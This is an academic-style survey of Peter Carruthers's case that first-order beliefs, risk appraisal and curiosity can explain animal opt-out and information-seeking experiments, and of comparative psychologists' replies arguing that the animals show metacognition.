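# Peter Carruthers on animal metacognition and its first-order explanations

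## What the animal experiments found and what counts as metacognition

Metacognition is cognition about one's own cognition, such as knowing that one has forgotten a name or doubting an answer one has just given. Since 1995, comparative psychologists have reported that some animals decline tests they would probably fail and look for missing information before they act. Many of these psychologists conclude that the animals monitor their own knowledge. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, argues that mental states about the world can explain the behaviour, so the experiments do not show that an animal represents any of its own mental states.

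### Declining a difficult trial

The research began with a 1995 study in which J. David Smith and his colleagues tested a bottlenose dolphin named Natua. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019) describe the task in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*. Natua heard a tone and touched one of two paddles. On half of the trials the tone was exactly 2,100 Hz, and the correct answer was "high". On the other half it was between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz, and the correct answer was "low". A tone of 1,200 Hz was easy to classify and one of 2,090 Hz was very hard. Once Natua had learned the task, the experimenters added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one. This kind of opt-out response lets a subject skip a trial and avoid the penalty for an error, which is usually a "time-out", a wait with no chance of reward.

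Natua could no longer tell low tones from the high one at about 2,080 Hz, and he used the third paddle most at about 2,085 Hz, roughly an eighth of a semitone below the high tone. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) recall in *Animal Metacognition* that on easy trials he swam at the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. On hard trials, near these pitches, he slowed down, wavered and waggled his head. Observers who did not know the pitch of each tone rated these behaviours, and the ratings rose and fell with pitch in the same pattern as his opt-outs.

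Later work mostly used macaques, which will complete about ten times as many trials in a day as a dolphin. In one version, a monkey sees a box of lit pixels on a screen and moves a cursor to one symbol for "sparse", another for "dense", or a question mark to opt out. The boxes come in 60 densities, each 1.8% denser than the one before. The lower 30 count as sparse and the upper 30 as dense, so the hardest trials are those around levels 30 and 31. Most macaques opt out more often as such discriminations get harder. Carruthers and Williams (2019) accept that finding in *Comparative Metacognition* and dispute only its interpretation.

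In a harder variant from 1997, two rhesus monkeys judged whether two boxes had the same density or different densities. The experimenters mixed trials at several overall densities, so that only the relation between the boxes mattered and no particular density could serve as a signal to opt out. The monkeys still opted out most when "same" and "different" were hardest to tell apart. Six people did the same task, and Smith and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the monkeys' and people's response profiles.

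### Declining a memory test

In the tasks above, the difficulty came from something on the screen or in the water that anyone could perceive. In 2001, Robert Hampton, a psychologist at Emory University, designed an experiment in which the difficulty lay in the monkey's memory. Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) describes the procedure. A rhesus monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick out the same picture from several. Hampton lengthened the delay until the monkeys performed better than chance but not perfectly. On some trials, the monkey could choose to take or decline the test after the delay, before the test pictures appeared. On other trials, it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a favourite reward, while declining guaranteed a less attractive one.

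The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, so they were declining when their memory was poor. Hampton then manipulated memory directly. After longer delays the monkeys declined more often. When he showed no picture at the start of the trial, leaving them nothing to remember, they declined on the great majority of trials. The pictures changed every day, so a monkey could not simply have learned which ones to avoid.

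### Looking before choosing

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter devised a task in 2001 that needed far less training. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, in view of the subject or behind a screen. The subject may then pick one tube, but can first bend down and look into the tubes. Looking takes effort and helps only a subject that does not know where the food is. Young children, chimpanzees and orangutans looked more often when they had not seen the food being hidden. In 2004, Hampton and two colleagues found the same in rhesus monkeys, using four tubes. They ran few critical trials, so the monkeys had little opportunity to learn a rule about when looking helped.

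Apes also take into account how hard it is to look. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, review studies in which experimenters made it harder to see inside the tubes. Apes looked less when they already knew where the food was and kept looking when they did not. Capuchin monkeys looked less in both conditions. In one study, capuchins looked into transparent tubes when they didn't need to, and into bent tubes that could never have revealed the food. In another, three of five capuchins looked significantly less often when they had watched the food being hidden. Subias and colleagues consider it unresolved whether capuchins have metacognition.

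### The metacognitive reading

In *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition*, Smith, Shields and Washburn (2004) concluded that simple reactions to stimuli could not explain the results of the early opt-out studies. They held that the animals have a higher-level decision-making process whose function parallels that of human conscious cognition. They left open whether the animals also feel uncertain, as people do. The ability that the experiments are supposed to reveal is called uncertainty monitoring.

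Smith, Jackson and Church give the example of someone in the shower who wonders whether the phone is ringing. That person would say "I don't know if the phone is ringing", using the word "I", and does not hear a third kind of sound between ringing and silence. They suggest that Natua may have been in the same position at 2,085 Hz. They are more definite about Hampton's monkeys, saying that on the trials without a picture, the monkeys knew that they did not know.

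Much of the argument rests on how closely the animals' performance resembles people's. *Uncertainty monitoring and metacognition by animals* (2005) ranks these results among the closest known matches between human and animal performance. People who do the tasks report that they opted out because they were aware of being unsure. If monkeys produce the same curves, it seems natural to explain their behavior the same way.

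Carruthers and Williams think this is weak evidence. People constantly interpret behaviour, including their own, by attributing mental states, and a person who looks back on an opt-out will correctly interpret it as the result of uncertainty. But they may not have been aware of the uncertainty at the time. Even if they were, the awareness may not have affected their choice, since the uncertainty alone might have produced it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are poor at identifying which of their thoughts and feelings caused them to act. A correlation of 0.98 is good evidence that monkeys and people handle the task in much the same way, but it doesn't show how either species does it.

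### Three kinds of explanation

The objection depends on a distinction between states about the world and states about the mind. "The left-hand line is longer" is a first-order thought because it is about a line. "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is a second-order thought because it is about the thinker's own mental state. An animal can be uncertain about the lines, in the sense that its belief is weak or keeps changing, without having a second-order thought. Subias and colleagues credit the psychologist Josef Perner with the view that this is the greatest obstacle to inferring metacognition from behaviour, since being in a state and knowing that one is in it can lead to the same action.

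There are three ways to explain an opt-out. An associative explanation appeals only to learned links between stimuli, responses and rewards. Tones near 2,100 Hz had often led Natua into errors and time-outs, while the third paddle led to an easy trial, so he may have learned to touch that paddle when he heard tones in that range. Hampton adds two possibilities that also need no self-monitoring. An animal might learn to use its own hesitation as a cue for opting out. Or it might have no strong tendency towards either main answer on a hard trial, and so opt out by default.

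For years the debate was mostly about explanations like these, and experimenters became good at testing them. In a 2006 study, Smith and his colleagues had two monkeys complete whole blocks of sparse-dense trials before getting any feedback. The monkeys then received all their rewards together, followed by all their time-outs, so they could not connect an outcome with a particular box. One of the two still opted out adaptively. He declined boxes at two density levels equally often, although he got 95% right at one level and 24% at the other. If he had been responding to past rewards and punishments, he should have declined the second far more often. This result is striking but comes from a single animal. Hampton's memory test has broader support, because the monkeys had to decide before they saw the test and carried the response over to new pictures and new delays. If animals opted out or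 searched by default, a more valuable reward should make them choose an answer sooner and look less, but apes and macaques in the tube task did not do this.

Carruthers favours flexible first-order explanations, in which the animal has much more than learned links. It has beliefs and goals, anticipates what each available action will lead to, and chooses accordingly, but it represents only things in the world, such as lines, tubes, food and time-outs. Carruthers treats opting out as a response to risk and searching as driven by something like curiosity. He and Williams state that they do not rely on associative explanations and accept that monkeys, apes and many other animals make flexible decisions.

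On a metacognitive explanation, the animal opts out or searches because it represents its own uncertainty, forgetting or ignorance. Evidence against an associative explanation does not by itself favour this one, because the flexible first-order explanation could still be correct. Hampton (2009), for example, listed four possible sources of control over the opt-out response: cues in the environment, the animal's own behaviour, competition between responses, and introspection. His memory test excluded the first three or made them unlikely, so he called introspection the most likely candidate, but he warned that he had considered only some of the alternatives. Hampton (2019) was more confident that some monkey metacognition rests on introspection of private mental states.

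Hampton calls something "private" if it is available only to the animal, like a memory but unlike the pitch of a tone. But a private state need not be second-order. A monkey's memory of a picture is about the picture, so Carruthers can agree that the monkeys used their memories while denying that they monitored them.

### Control of a process and representation of it

Some of the disagreement is about the word "metacognition". Hampton defines it broadly, so that an experiment demonstrates metacognition if it meets four criteria. There must be a behaviour that the experimenter can score for accuracy or efficiency, variation in how well the animal performs it, a second behaviour such as declining or looking, and a correlation between the two. Hampton notes that Natua met all four, but says that meeting them does not reveal the mechanism. Under his definition, even an associative explanation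 of Natua's behaviour would be an explanation of metacognition.

Carruthers and Williams ask for more. They distinguish two meanings psychologists have given to calling a process metacognitive. In the first, the process stands above another and controls it. In the second, the process represents the one it controls. They take the second meaning from research on humans, which defines metacognition as thinking about one's own thinking.

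There is good evidence that opting out draws on executive processes, which direct and regulate other mental processes. Smith and his colleagues drew this conclusion from a 2013 experiment in which they gave macaques a memory task to do at the same time as the sparse-dense task. The extra load disrupted the macaques' opt-outs but not their "sparse" and "dense" responses. Carruthers does not need to deny this conclusion.

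Controlling perception from a higher level does not by itself make a process metacognitive. When someone listens for one voice in a crowded room, attention strengthens the processing of that voice and weakens the processing of other sounds. But attention is directed at the voice, and nobody classes it as metacognition or supposes that listeners must represent their own hearing in order to attend.

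Even monitoring can be first-order. Carruthers and Williams describe a brain system that keeps track of what a person perceives or remembers but is not currently attending to, and that competes for attention when something relevant turns up. For example, a movement in the undergrowth draws the eye because it might be a snake. The system assesses the possible snake without needing to represent the visual experience of one. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Whether this counts as metacognition depends largely on whether "monitor" implies representing those processes or only responding to what they represent.

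Many comparative psychologists do not require an animal to have concepts such as "uncertainty" or "memory" to count as metacognitive. Carruthers and Williams see two ways to relax that requirement and still mean what researchers on humans mean by metacognition. The animal might register its own mental processes much as it perceives a colour, which it can do without a concept of the colour. Or it might think about one of its mental states without recognising it as mental, much as a walker who sees a dark shape in the forest can think "that might be dangerous" without realising that it is a bear. In both cases the animal still represents its own state, just as perceiving a colour represents the colour and the walker's thought is about the bear. An animal that opts out through metacognition must therefore represent its uncertainty as well as be uncertain.

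## The first-order explanation and the psychologists' replies, 2003 to 2016

Carruthers first made his case in 2003, in a short commentary published with Smith, Shields and Washburn's survey of the opt-out studies in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He objected that they had drawn a false dichotomy, treating the failure of associative explanations as evidence of metacognition and so overlooking the flexible first-order explanations in between.

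Carruthers worked out first-order explanations of opting out, the search for missing information and the memory tests in *Meta-cognition in animals: a skeptical look* (2008).

### Beliefs and desires of different strengths

The explanations in the 2008 paper all assume that beliefs and desires come in degrees. A monkey can believe more or less strongly that a box is dense, just as it can want food more or less. Suppose a monkey looking at a very full box believes to degree 0.98 that the box is dense. Its plan to choose "dense" is then strong and its plan to choose "sparse" is weak. Near the boundary between dense and sparse, the degrees might be 0.55 and 0.45, so the two plans are almost equally strong. The monkey is now uncertain, but its belief is still about the box.

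If the strongest plan always won, a monkey whose plans had strengths of 0.55 and 0.45 would choose "dense" and have no reason to hesitate or look again. Carruthers therefore added a gate-keeping mechanism. When conflicting plans are "too close to one another in strength", the animal holds back from whichever is strongest at that moment and starts gathering information instead (quoted in Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009, *Metacognition is Prior*).

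This fits an ape that bends down to look into a tube. It fits the opt-out response less well, because touching a third paddle gathers no information about the tone. In that case, the mechanism would hold back both main plans, leaving the animal free to do the one other thing it knows will end the trial without a time-out.

### Passing a memory test by remembering

Hampton's memory test looks harder to explain in this way, since the monkey accepts or declines before the test pictures appear. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition* (2014), a comment on a paper by Smith, Couchman and Beran, Carruthers answers that the monkey needs to have a memory but does not need to know that it has one. During the delay, the monkey may keep an image of the picture active in working memory, the short-term store for information in use. Or it may retrieve an image from long-term memory when it has to choose. If a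 sufficiently vivid image is present, the monkey takes the test, and otherwise it declines. The image supplies the X in a rule of the form "take the test only if X was on the screen", which refers to a picture and a screen but not to memory.

Retrieving a memory doesn't require thinking about memory either. The search requires only a question about the past, such as "What was on the screen?", and the answer is again about a picture, though the person might say afterwards, "I was trying to remember what had been on the screen." Carruthers supports this with evidence that autistic people can retrieve and use memories successfully, even though they often have severe difficulty representing mental states.

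The explanation covers Hampton's main results. After a long delay the image is more often too faint, and when the trial began without a picture there is no image at all, so the monkey declines the test. One could object to the phrase "sufficiently vivid" because vividness is a feature of the image, not the picture, and a monkey that checked how vivid its image was would be monitoring a mental state. Carruthers can reply that vividness may have its effect without being checked. A faint image may fail to trigger the rule, just as a faint sound may fail to wake a sleeper who isn't judging how loud it is. Hampton's results cannot show which of these happens, because a monkey would decline on the same trials either way.

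### Opting out without immediate feedback

Couchman and colleagues complained that Carruthers had relied on the field's earliest methods and oldest data. They granted that he was partly right, since Smith and others had modelled similar response strategies mathematically in 2008 and found that first-order strategies could explain some of the animal results. But Couchman and colleagues thought that such strategies could not explain the results of newer experiments.

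Their main example came from Smith, Redford and colleagues' *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals* (2006), in which one of two monkeys opted out adaptively although its rewards and time-outs arrived only at the end of each block. Couchman and colleagues argued that the delay removed every cue that could have produced graded first-order beliefs, so the monkey must have followed its own subjective view of the task. In a later experiment, reported in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues gave people and monkeys a series of quite different tasks, again withholding all feedback until the end of each block. The monkeys carried the opt-out response over from one task to the next.

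The best answer is that the delay broke the link between outcomes and particular boxes, but the monkey still saw each box and formed a stronger or weaker belief about it. A first-order explanation needs only that belief and the monkey's knowledge, from training, of what right and wrong answers lead to.

The first-order explanation can also explain the most striking detail of the 2006 study, that the successful monkey opted out equally often at two density levels where his accuracy was very different. His own boundary between "sparse" and "dense" may have been some way from the experimenters'. Two levels equally far from his boundary, one on each side, would then leave him equally unsure, even if he was usually right about one and usually wrong about the other. His opt-outs would still follow his subjective view, but of the boxes rather than of his own mental state.

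Deferred feedback therefore counts only against associative explanations. In 2014 Carruthers endorsed Smith and colleagues' criticism of those explanations but in effect repeated his 2003 complaint. He wrote that Smith and colleagues were still focused on the contrast between associative and non-associative processes, when they should have been comparing different kinds of non-associative process.

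### Whether the gate-keeper is metacognitive

Couchman and colleagues raised a sharper objection to the gate-keeping mechanism. As they described it, the mechanism assesses whether the outputs of first-order cognition can produce a correct response. When they cannot, it switches the animal to another strategy, such as looking for information or opting out. Couchman and colleagues argued that every theorist in the field means something like this by "metacognition", so Carruthers had reintroduced metacognition under another name.

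Carruthers gave the best answer in his 2014 comment, which distinguished control from representation. He agreed that the experiments are strong evidence of executive control in monkeys. To keep control and representation separate, he urged both sides to drop the word "metacognition" and speak of "executive" and "metarepresentational" processes instead.

A gate-keeper could easily be purely executive. For example, each plan might suppress its rival in proportion to its own strength, with the animal acting only once one plan has a clear lead. Two nearly equal plans would suppress each other about equally, and the animal would pause. Nothing in this arrangement represents a plan or the chance that a plan is correct. Couchman and colleagues write that the gate-keeper assesses the outputs, but that claim is not in the passage they quote from Carruthers.

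Still, this answer works only if metacognition requires representing mental states, and some researchers define it more loosely. One widely used definition, which goes back to the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, requires only that one component receive information about the state of a cognitive process and control that process. A gate-keeper that responds to the strengths of plans may well qualify. Comstock (2019), an ethicist, uses a much stricter definition and argues that gate-keeping is not metacognition because metacognition is conscious by definition. Comstock reasons that thinking about the contents of one's own cognitive states means thinking about oneself, and that it is hard to see how anyone could do that without being conscious of it. Carruthers's requirement is weaker, since a representation of a mental state need not be conscious.

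Whether the gate-keeper is metacognitive may depend on which reasonable definition we use. But even if we call it metacognitive, that would not mean the monkey has thoughts about its own mind, and Smith and his colleagues wanted to show more than a monkey's ability to pause when its plans conflict.

### Bad feelings about imagined actions

In 2012 Carruthers and J. Brendan Ritchie published a different explanation of opting out, in a chapter called *The emergence of metacognition: affect and uncertainty in animals*. It draws on research into how people decide when they do not talk themselves through the options. They imagine the actions open to them, anticipate the likely outcomes and respond to each with a good or bad feeling, which guides the choice.

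In Carruthers's 2014 summary, a monkey facing a hard box rehearses pressing the "dense" key, which puts a representation of the press into working memory. Since the monkey can hardly tell whether the box is dense, and knows how the experiment works, it appraises the press as unlikely to succeed. The appraisal produces a bad feeling directed at the imagined press, which now seems a poor choice. Rehearsing "sparse" has the same result. The opt-out response leads straight to the next trial and looks better, so the monkey takes it. This explanation needs no separate gate-keeper to hold back the plans to press "dense" or "sparse".

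Rehearsal also uses working memory, which would explain why a second memory task disrupted the macaques' opt-outs in the 2013 experiment.

A monkey's forecast of its own failure can depend on its uncertainty without being about that uncertainty, though a critic might reply that such a forecast is already a judgement about oneself. A driver who slows down in fog may be thinking only about the road, even though the danger depends on how little the driver can see. Similarly, the monkey may predict "This press will probably bring a time-out" without judging "I am probably wrong about this box." The two thoughts lead to the same action and become more or less likely together, so a finding that opt-outs rise with uncertainty does not show whether the monkey is appraising risk or monitoring its uncertainty.

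Carruthers identified a way to tell the two explanations apart in people. Some people are poor at representing mental states but have a normal working memory. If risk appraisal produces opt-outs, these people should opt out at the right times, but their judgements of their own uncertainty should correlate much less with the task's difficulty and with their performance. As far as he knew in 2014, nobody had tested this. He and others did so in a 2019 study of autistic adults.

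### Why capuchins rarely opt out

Smith and his colleagues also argued from differences between species. In *The Psychological Organization of Uncertainty Responses* (2009), Michael Beran and colleagues gave capuchins two versions of the density task. In one, the third response meant "middle" and was correct for boxes of intermediate density; in the other, it was an opt-out. The capuchins used "middle" easily but almost never opted out. When the experimenters gave the two tasks the same overall pace and reward structure, five of the six capuchins still did this, while the sixth also opted out appropriately. Couchman and colleagues add that in a 1999 study, pigeons failed to opt out even when they had strong first-order reasons to.

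Smith (2009) likened the capuchins, which failed to opt out, to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story that provided the crucial clue by doing nothing in the night. Capuchins can pick out the boxes in the middle and attach a response to them, so they should have managed to opt out if it took only first-order abilities. Smith and his colleagues inferred that macaques, which do opt out, must be using something more than those abilities.

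Carruthers and Ritchie replied that capuchins may just be less sensitive to risk, perhaps because they forage differently from macaques. Carruthers and Williams pointed out that in the original task, an animal that guesses still earns a reward half the time. An animal that does not much mind a time-out has little reason to give up that chance.

In an example with invented numbers, a reward is worth 1, an error is worth −0.5, and opting out is worth 0. If the animal's chance of being right is *p*, then responding is worth *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average. With two options, a pure guess is right half the time and is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is better than opting out, so the animal should answer every trial, however hard. With six options, a guess is right one time in six and is worth about 0.17 − 0.42 = −0.25, so the animal should opt out rather than guess.

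The penalty for an error can represent how much an animal minds a time-out. With the other values unchanged, opting out is better than a two-way guess only if the penalty is more than 1, and better than a six-way guess if it is more than 0.2. Animals for which the penalty is between 0.2 and 1 would therefore opt out of the six-way guess but not the two-way one, as Carruthers and Ritchie suggest capuchins do. For macaques, the penalty might be above 1. They might also value the opt-out at more than 0, since it brings the next chance of a reward sooner.

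In 2016, Beran, Smith and two colleagues tested capuchins on a discrimination among six items instead of two. Carruthers and Williams report that this cut the chance of success by guessing from 50% to below 20%, and that the capuchins began to opt out adaptively. Carruthers and Williams regard this as confirming the 2012 suggestion. It shows that capuchins can use the opt-out response when guessing is unlikely to succeed. Testing whether they tolerate more risk than macaques would require comparing the two species at several levels of risk.

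A metacognitive account can also predict the 2016 result. An animal that monitors its own uncertainty must still decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, and that should depend on the odds and the stakes. A capuchin might know that it is unsure between two options and guess anyway, but opt out when there are six, because it then has more to be unsure about and more to lose. The result is therefore compatible with both explanations of the macaques' behaviour. But it seriously weakens the argument from the capuchins, because their failure to opt out no longer indicates that they lack an ability that macaques have.

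That argument had a weakness even before 2016. In *Foundations of Metacognition*, which also contains Carruthers and Ritchie's chapter, Couchman and colleagues suggested that capuchins feel uncertain but do not know that they are, and so cannot act on the feeling. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks what the feeling does in capuchins if it cannot guide behaviour until the animal reflects on it. Carruthers and Ritchie can answer this, because on their account a bad feeling about an action directly steers the animal away from it.

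Other capuchin results are mixed. Subias and colleagues describe a memory experiment by Kazuo Fujita in which two capuchins escaped more trials after longer delays, when their accuracy was lower. They still accepted trials on which they were likely to fail, and only one was more accurate on tests it had chosen than on tests it had to take. Either a high tolerance for risk or a weak ability to monitor memory would produce this pattern.

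### Knowing one's own mind by mindreading

These experiments bear on Carruthers's larger theory of self-knowledge. In a 2009 article and a 2011 book, *The Opacity of Mind*, he argued that people learn what they themselves believe, want or intend through mindreading, the same ability they use to attribute mental states to others. On this theory, people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, but with extra evidence such as their own inner speech and mental images. Rimkevičius examines the theory in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* (2020), which takes its title from the theory's name. The main alternative, as Carruthers, Fletcher and Ritchie describe it in *The evolution of self-knowledge*, is that self-knowledge first evolved for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.

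The theory shaped what Carruthers counted as metacognition in this period. If knowing one's own mind means applying concepts such as "belief" and "want" to oneself, an animal without those concepts cannot know its own mind. Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, observes that whether the opt-out tests show metacognition depends on this requirement, which the philosopher Joëlle Proust rejects.

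It also gave Carruthers a reason to resist the psychologists' conclusion. He acknowledged in 2009 that metacognition in a species without mindreading would be dramatic evidence against his view. Couchman and colleagues thought such evidence already existed and accused him of a double standard. They wrote that he found simpler explanations for all the experiments on animal metacognition but took the experiments on animal mindreading at face value, although those are open to simpler explanations too.

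Couchman and colleagues have a point. An ape that avoids food in front of a dominant rival may be representing what the rival sees, or only which way the rival is facing. Anyone who defends a first-order explanation of opting out should take the second possibility seriously too. But Couchman and colleagues are wrong to call Carruthers's explanations behaviourist, because he credits animals with beliefs, desires and foresight.

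An even-handed standard would not necessarily harm Carruthers's theory either. A strict standard might leave animals with neither metacognition nor mindreading, which is compatible with the theory. A lenient standard is a greater threat, because researchers have reported metacognition in rats, and few people credit rats with mindreading. But this objection depends on accepting the metacognitive reading of the rat and monkey experiments, which is the point in dispute.

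Couchman and colleagues also asked how mindreading could have come first. The first animal to attribute a want to another would not have known that it had ever wanted anything itself, and they asked where it would have got the concept of wanting. They assume that an animal has to get the concept by noticing its own wants. Natural selection might instead have favoured the concept because it helped animals predict what others would do. Carruthers and Williams think that human infants start with a few basic concepts of this kind, including "think", "want" and "see".

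Carruthers and Williams argue from evolution that metacognition does not go far back among primates. If it did, they write, people should be much better at it than they are. Learning and negotiating with others matter so much in human life that selection should have made an inherited ability to monitor one's own thinking fast and reliable. But people's metacognitive judgements are only weakly accurate. The ability also develops late in childhood, varies by culture and seems to depend partly on instruction, whereas mindreading appears in infancy and seems to be universal.

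They consider the objection that people also learn exact arithmetic late and through teaching, yet many animals can estimate numbers. They reply that exact arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, too recent for selection to have built much on the older ability. They concede, however, that an ability can exist in an ancestor without improving in its descendants. Evidence that people are poor at judging their own confidence or learning is of little use in determining whether monkeys have a simpler, wordless way of monitoring uncertainty.

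## Curiosity, mental effort and metacognition without concepts, from 2018

Risk appraisal explains why an animal might decline a test, but not why a monkey bends down to look into a tube. In 2018 Carruthers proposed a separate explanation for searching, based on curiosity, and in 2019 he and David Williams applied it to the animal experiments.

### Curiosity as a question about the world

Carruthers treats curiosity as a questioning attitude, a motivating state whose content is a question, such as "where the food is". That question refers to food and a place but not to anyone's mind. Philosophers and psychologists have usually described curiosity as a desire to know or learn something, which would make it second-order, since knowing is a mental state. On his account, curiosity makes the animal approach, look or sniff, and it normally lasts until the animal acquires a belief that answers the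 question, such as "the food is in the left tube".

Ignorance triggers curiosity, but Carruthers and Williams argue that an animal need not represent its ignorance to be curious. They imagine a hungry bird that searches its memory for a place where it stored food. When the search fails, the failure prompts the question of where food is, and the bird starts foraging.

People who look before choosing would say they looked because they didn't know. Carruthers and Williams consider this explanation a mistake built into common sense. They argue that curiosity is not among the basic concepts infants start with, so people later have to construct it from concepts such as "want" and "think".

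Their evidence includes experiments in which monkeys and pigeons give up part of a reward to learn a few seconds early whether it is coming, although the information cannot affect the outcome. In one, from 2009, pigeons preferred an option that rewarded them 50% of the time to one that rewarded them 75% of the time. Hunger alone cannot explain such choices. But a pigeon that wanted to *know* whether food was coming would choose the same way, so we cannot tell from the choices what curiosity represents. As further support, Carruthers and Williams cite the basic drive to explore that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp identified in rats and cats. They point out that few comparative researchers credit either animal with metacognition, so they prefer a first-order explanation of the drive.

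Infants also explore in ways that fit particular questions. A 10-month-old who has seen an object apparently pass through a wall will bang it on a surface, while one who has seen it hang in the air will drop it repeatedly.

Animals that fail to search are harder for the theory to explain. Capuchins often don't look first when they lack information, and pigeons don't seek out stimuli they need for a matching task. Carruthers and Williams suggest that species differ in cognitive style, with capuchins trying everything quickly and macaques being more cautious. This is possible, but it explains little until someone measures cognitive style separately from the failures to search.

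They also propose a test in people. If searching requires metacognition, judging one's own confidence at the same time should disrupt the search more than an equally hard first-order task would. They predict that the two tasks will disrupt it equally.

### Opting out and stated confidence

Carruthers and Williams had already helped to run the opt-out test that Carruthers outlined in 2014. In *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*, Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied 21 autistic adults and 22 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. Because autistic people tend to have difficulty with mindreading, they expected the autistic group to judge their own confidence less accurately but to opt out just as well.

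In the first task, participants chose the longer of two lines or the patch with more dots. They won 10p for a correct answer, lost 10p for an error, and could click an arrow to skip the trial at no cost. In the second task they could not skip, but after each choice they answered the question "Are you confident?" Nicholson and colleagues scored these answers with a statistic called gamma:

G = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

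Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of correct and incorrect choices followed by "yes", and *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers followed by "no". A score of 1 means that confidence matched accuracy as closely as the measure allows, and 0 means that the two were unrelated.

In both groups, the trials people skipped were harder than the ones they attempted, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose which to skip. The autistic adults' confidence judgments were less accurate, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Mindreading scores explained 14% of the variation in the accuracy of confidence judgments, but less than 1% of the variation in skipping. How well people chose which trials to skip correlated only weakly with the accuracy of their confidence judgments (0.12, not statistically significant).

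That low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 43 participants the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.41. The true correlation could be as large as the one between mindreading and confidence accuracy, which was 0.38. The opt-out scores also rested on very few responses. On average, autistic participants skipped about four of the 60 trials (6%) and the others skipped about eight (13%).

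The payments gave them little reason to skip, because a pure guess was worth nothing on average, the same as skipping, and any better-informed answer was worth more. Never skipping was therefore the most profitable strategy, yet anyone who followed it scored zero for adaptive opting out. Such scores add noise that can hide a real correlation.

A follow-up by Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, avoided the problem by using a betting task, also modelled on work with monkeys. In it, 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and adolescents compared two patches and then chose one of two shapes. One shape won or lost them 30 points, depending on whether their comparison was right, and the other won or lost 10. In the explicit version, "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you confident?" carried the same stakes as the two shapes. The autistic group again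 did worse only on the explicit version, and the correlation between the two versions was −0.001.

In a second experiment, 160 non-autistic adults did one version or the other, either by itself or while listening to recorded phrases and naming the speaker's state of mind. The extra mindreading made their confidence judgments less accurate, but not their bets. In a third experiment, people identified the speaker's gender instead, and their confidence judgments were not significantly less accurate. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that naming a state of mind may be harder than identifying gender, in which case general distraction could have reduced accuracy in the second experiment.

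Together, the studies make it likely that people can opt out or bet sensibly without the ability they use to report their confidence. They do not show that opting out involves no metacognition. Nicholson and colleagues accept that there may be several kinds of metacognition, and that their two types of task may draw on different ones. In 2019 they did not claim that macaques lack metacognition or opt out without using it.

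Carruthers and Williams reply that there is little reason to believe in two separate capacities. Accepting two capacities would also undermine two popular arguments, because monkeys' opt-outs would no longer look like a first step towards human self-awareness, and people's reports of why they opted out would be weak evidence of why monkeys do.

### Proust's case for procedural metacognition

Joëlle Proust, a philosopher at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, argues that there are two kinds of metacognition. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), she defends the procedural kind, in which an animal or person monitors and controls its own cognition through feelings, without using concepts of mental states.

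When someone tries to remember a name, the search has features unrelated to the name itself, such as how soon an answer starts to come, how long the search takes and how many rival names come up. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people's judgments of their own memory depend mostly on such cues. People do not notice the cues, but they notice the resulting feeling of knowing or doubt. Experience calibrates this feeling, so if quick answers have usually been right, a quick answer feels right. The person then uses the feeling and what is at stake to decide whether to answer, skip or keep searching.

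On this account, an animal learns both from rewards and from how well its own processing has gone. Proust points to children who can do this before they can describe it. In a 2008 study, children of about three and a half learned pairs of items and could skip questions about them. When the experimenters later made them answer the skipped questions too, they were less accurate on those than on the ones they had chosen to answer. In a 2013 study, children of the same age reported their confidence unreliably on a scale of five smiley faces, but looked longer at the confident faces when they had remembered correctly.

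Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider tested infants of 12 and 18 months in 2016. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, and after a delay the infant pointed to a box and searched it. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the experimenters could measure how long the infant kept searching. Infants searched longer after correct choices, in a way that also depended on the delay. Proust takes this as evidence against explaining persistence by the strength of the memory, because she thinks persistence would then depend only on the delay. But memories of the same age can differ in strength, so an infant with a strong memory of where the toy went would tend both to choose correctly and to keep looking.

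The neural evidence comes from experiments on rats by Adam Kepecs and his colleagues, first published in 2008. The rats learned to identify the main component of a mixture of odours. The reward came several seconds after the choice, and a rat could give up waiting and start a new trial. The researchers used the time it was willing to wait as a measure of its confidence. About 20% of the neurons they recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, predicted whether the choice was correct. The same mixture could lead to a correct choice on one trial and an error on another, with different waiting times and neural activity, so a learned link between the odour and the reward could not explain the results.

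A first-order explanation can still account for them. Perception is noisy, so the same mixture can seem clearly dominated by one odour on one trial and nearly balanced on the next. Errors on fairly easy mixtures happen when noise pushes the evidence to the wrong side, usually only slightly. A rat that waits in proportion to the evidence for its choice will therefore wait longer after correct choices, though it is estimating only how likely food is to arrive. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, an anonymous manuscript on Carruthers's university website, cites several studies that treat such confidence as first-order estimation of likelihood.

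Some results from monkeys are harder to explain. Subias and colleagues describe studies in which monkeys with impaired prefrontal function still perceived or remembered things but behaved as if they did not. They also report that monkeys have metacognitive illusions, in which a misleading cue makes them overestimate or underestimate their performance. If a monkey opted out simply because its memory was absent, its decisions should not diverge from its memory in these ways.

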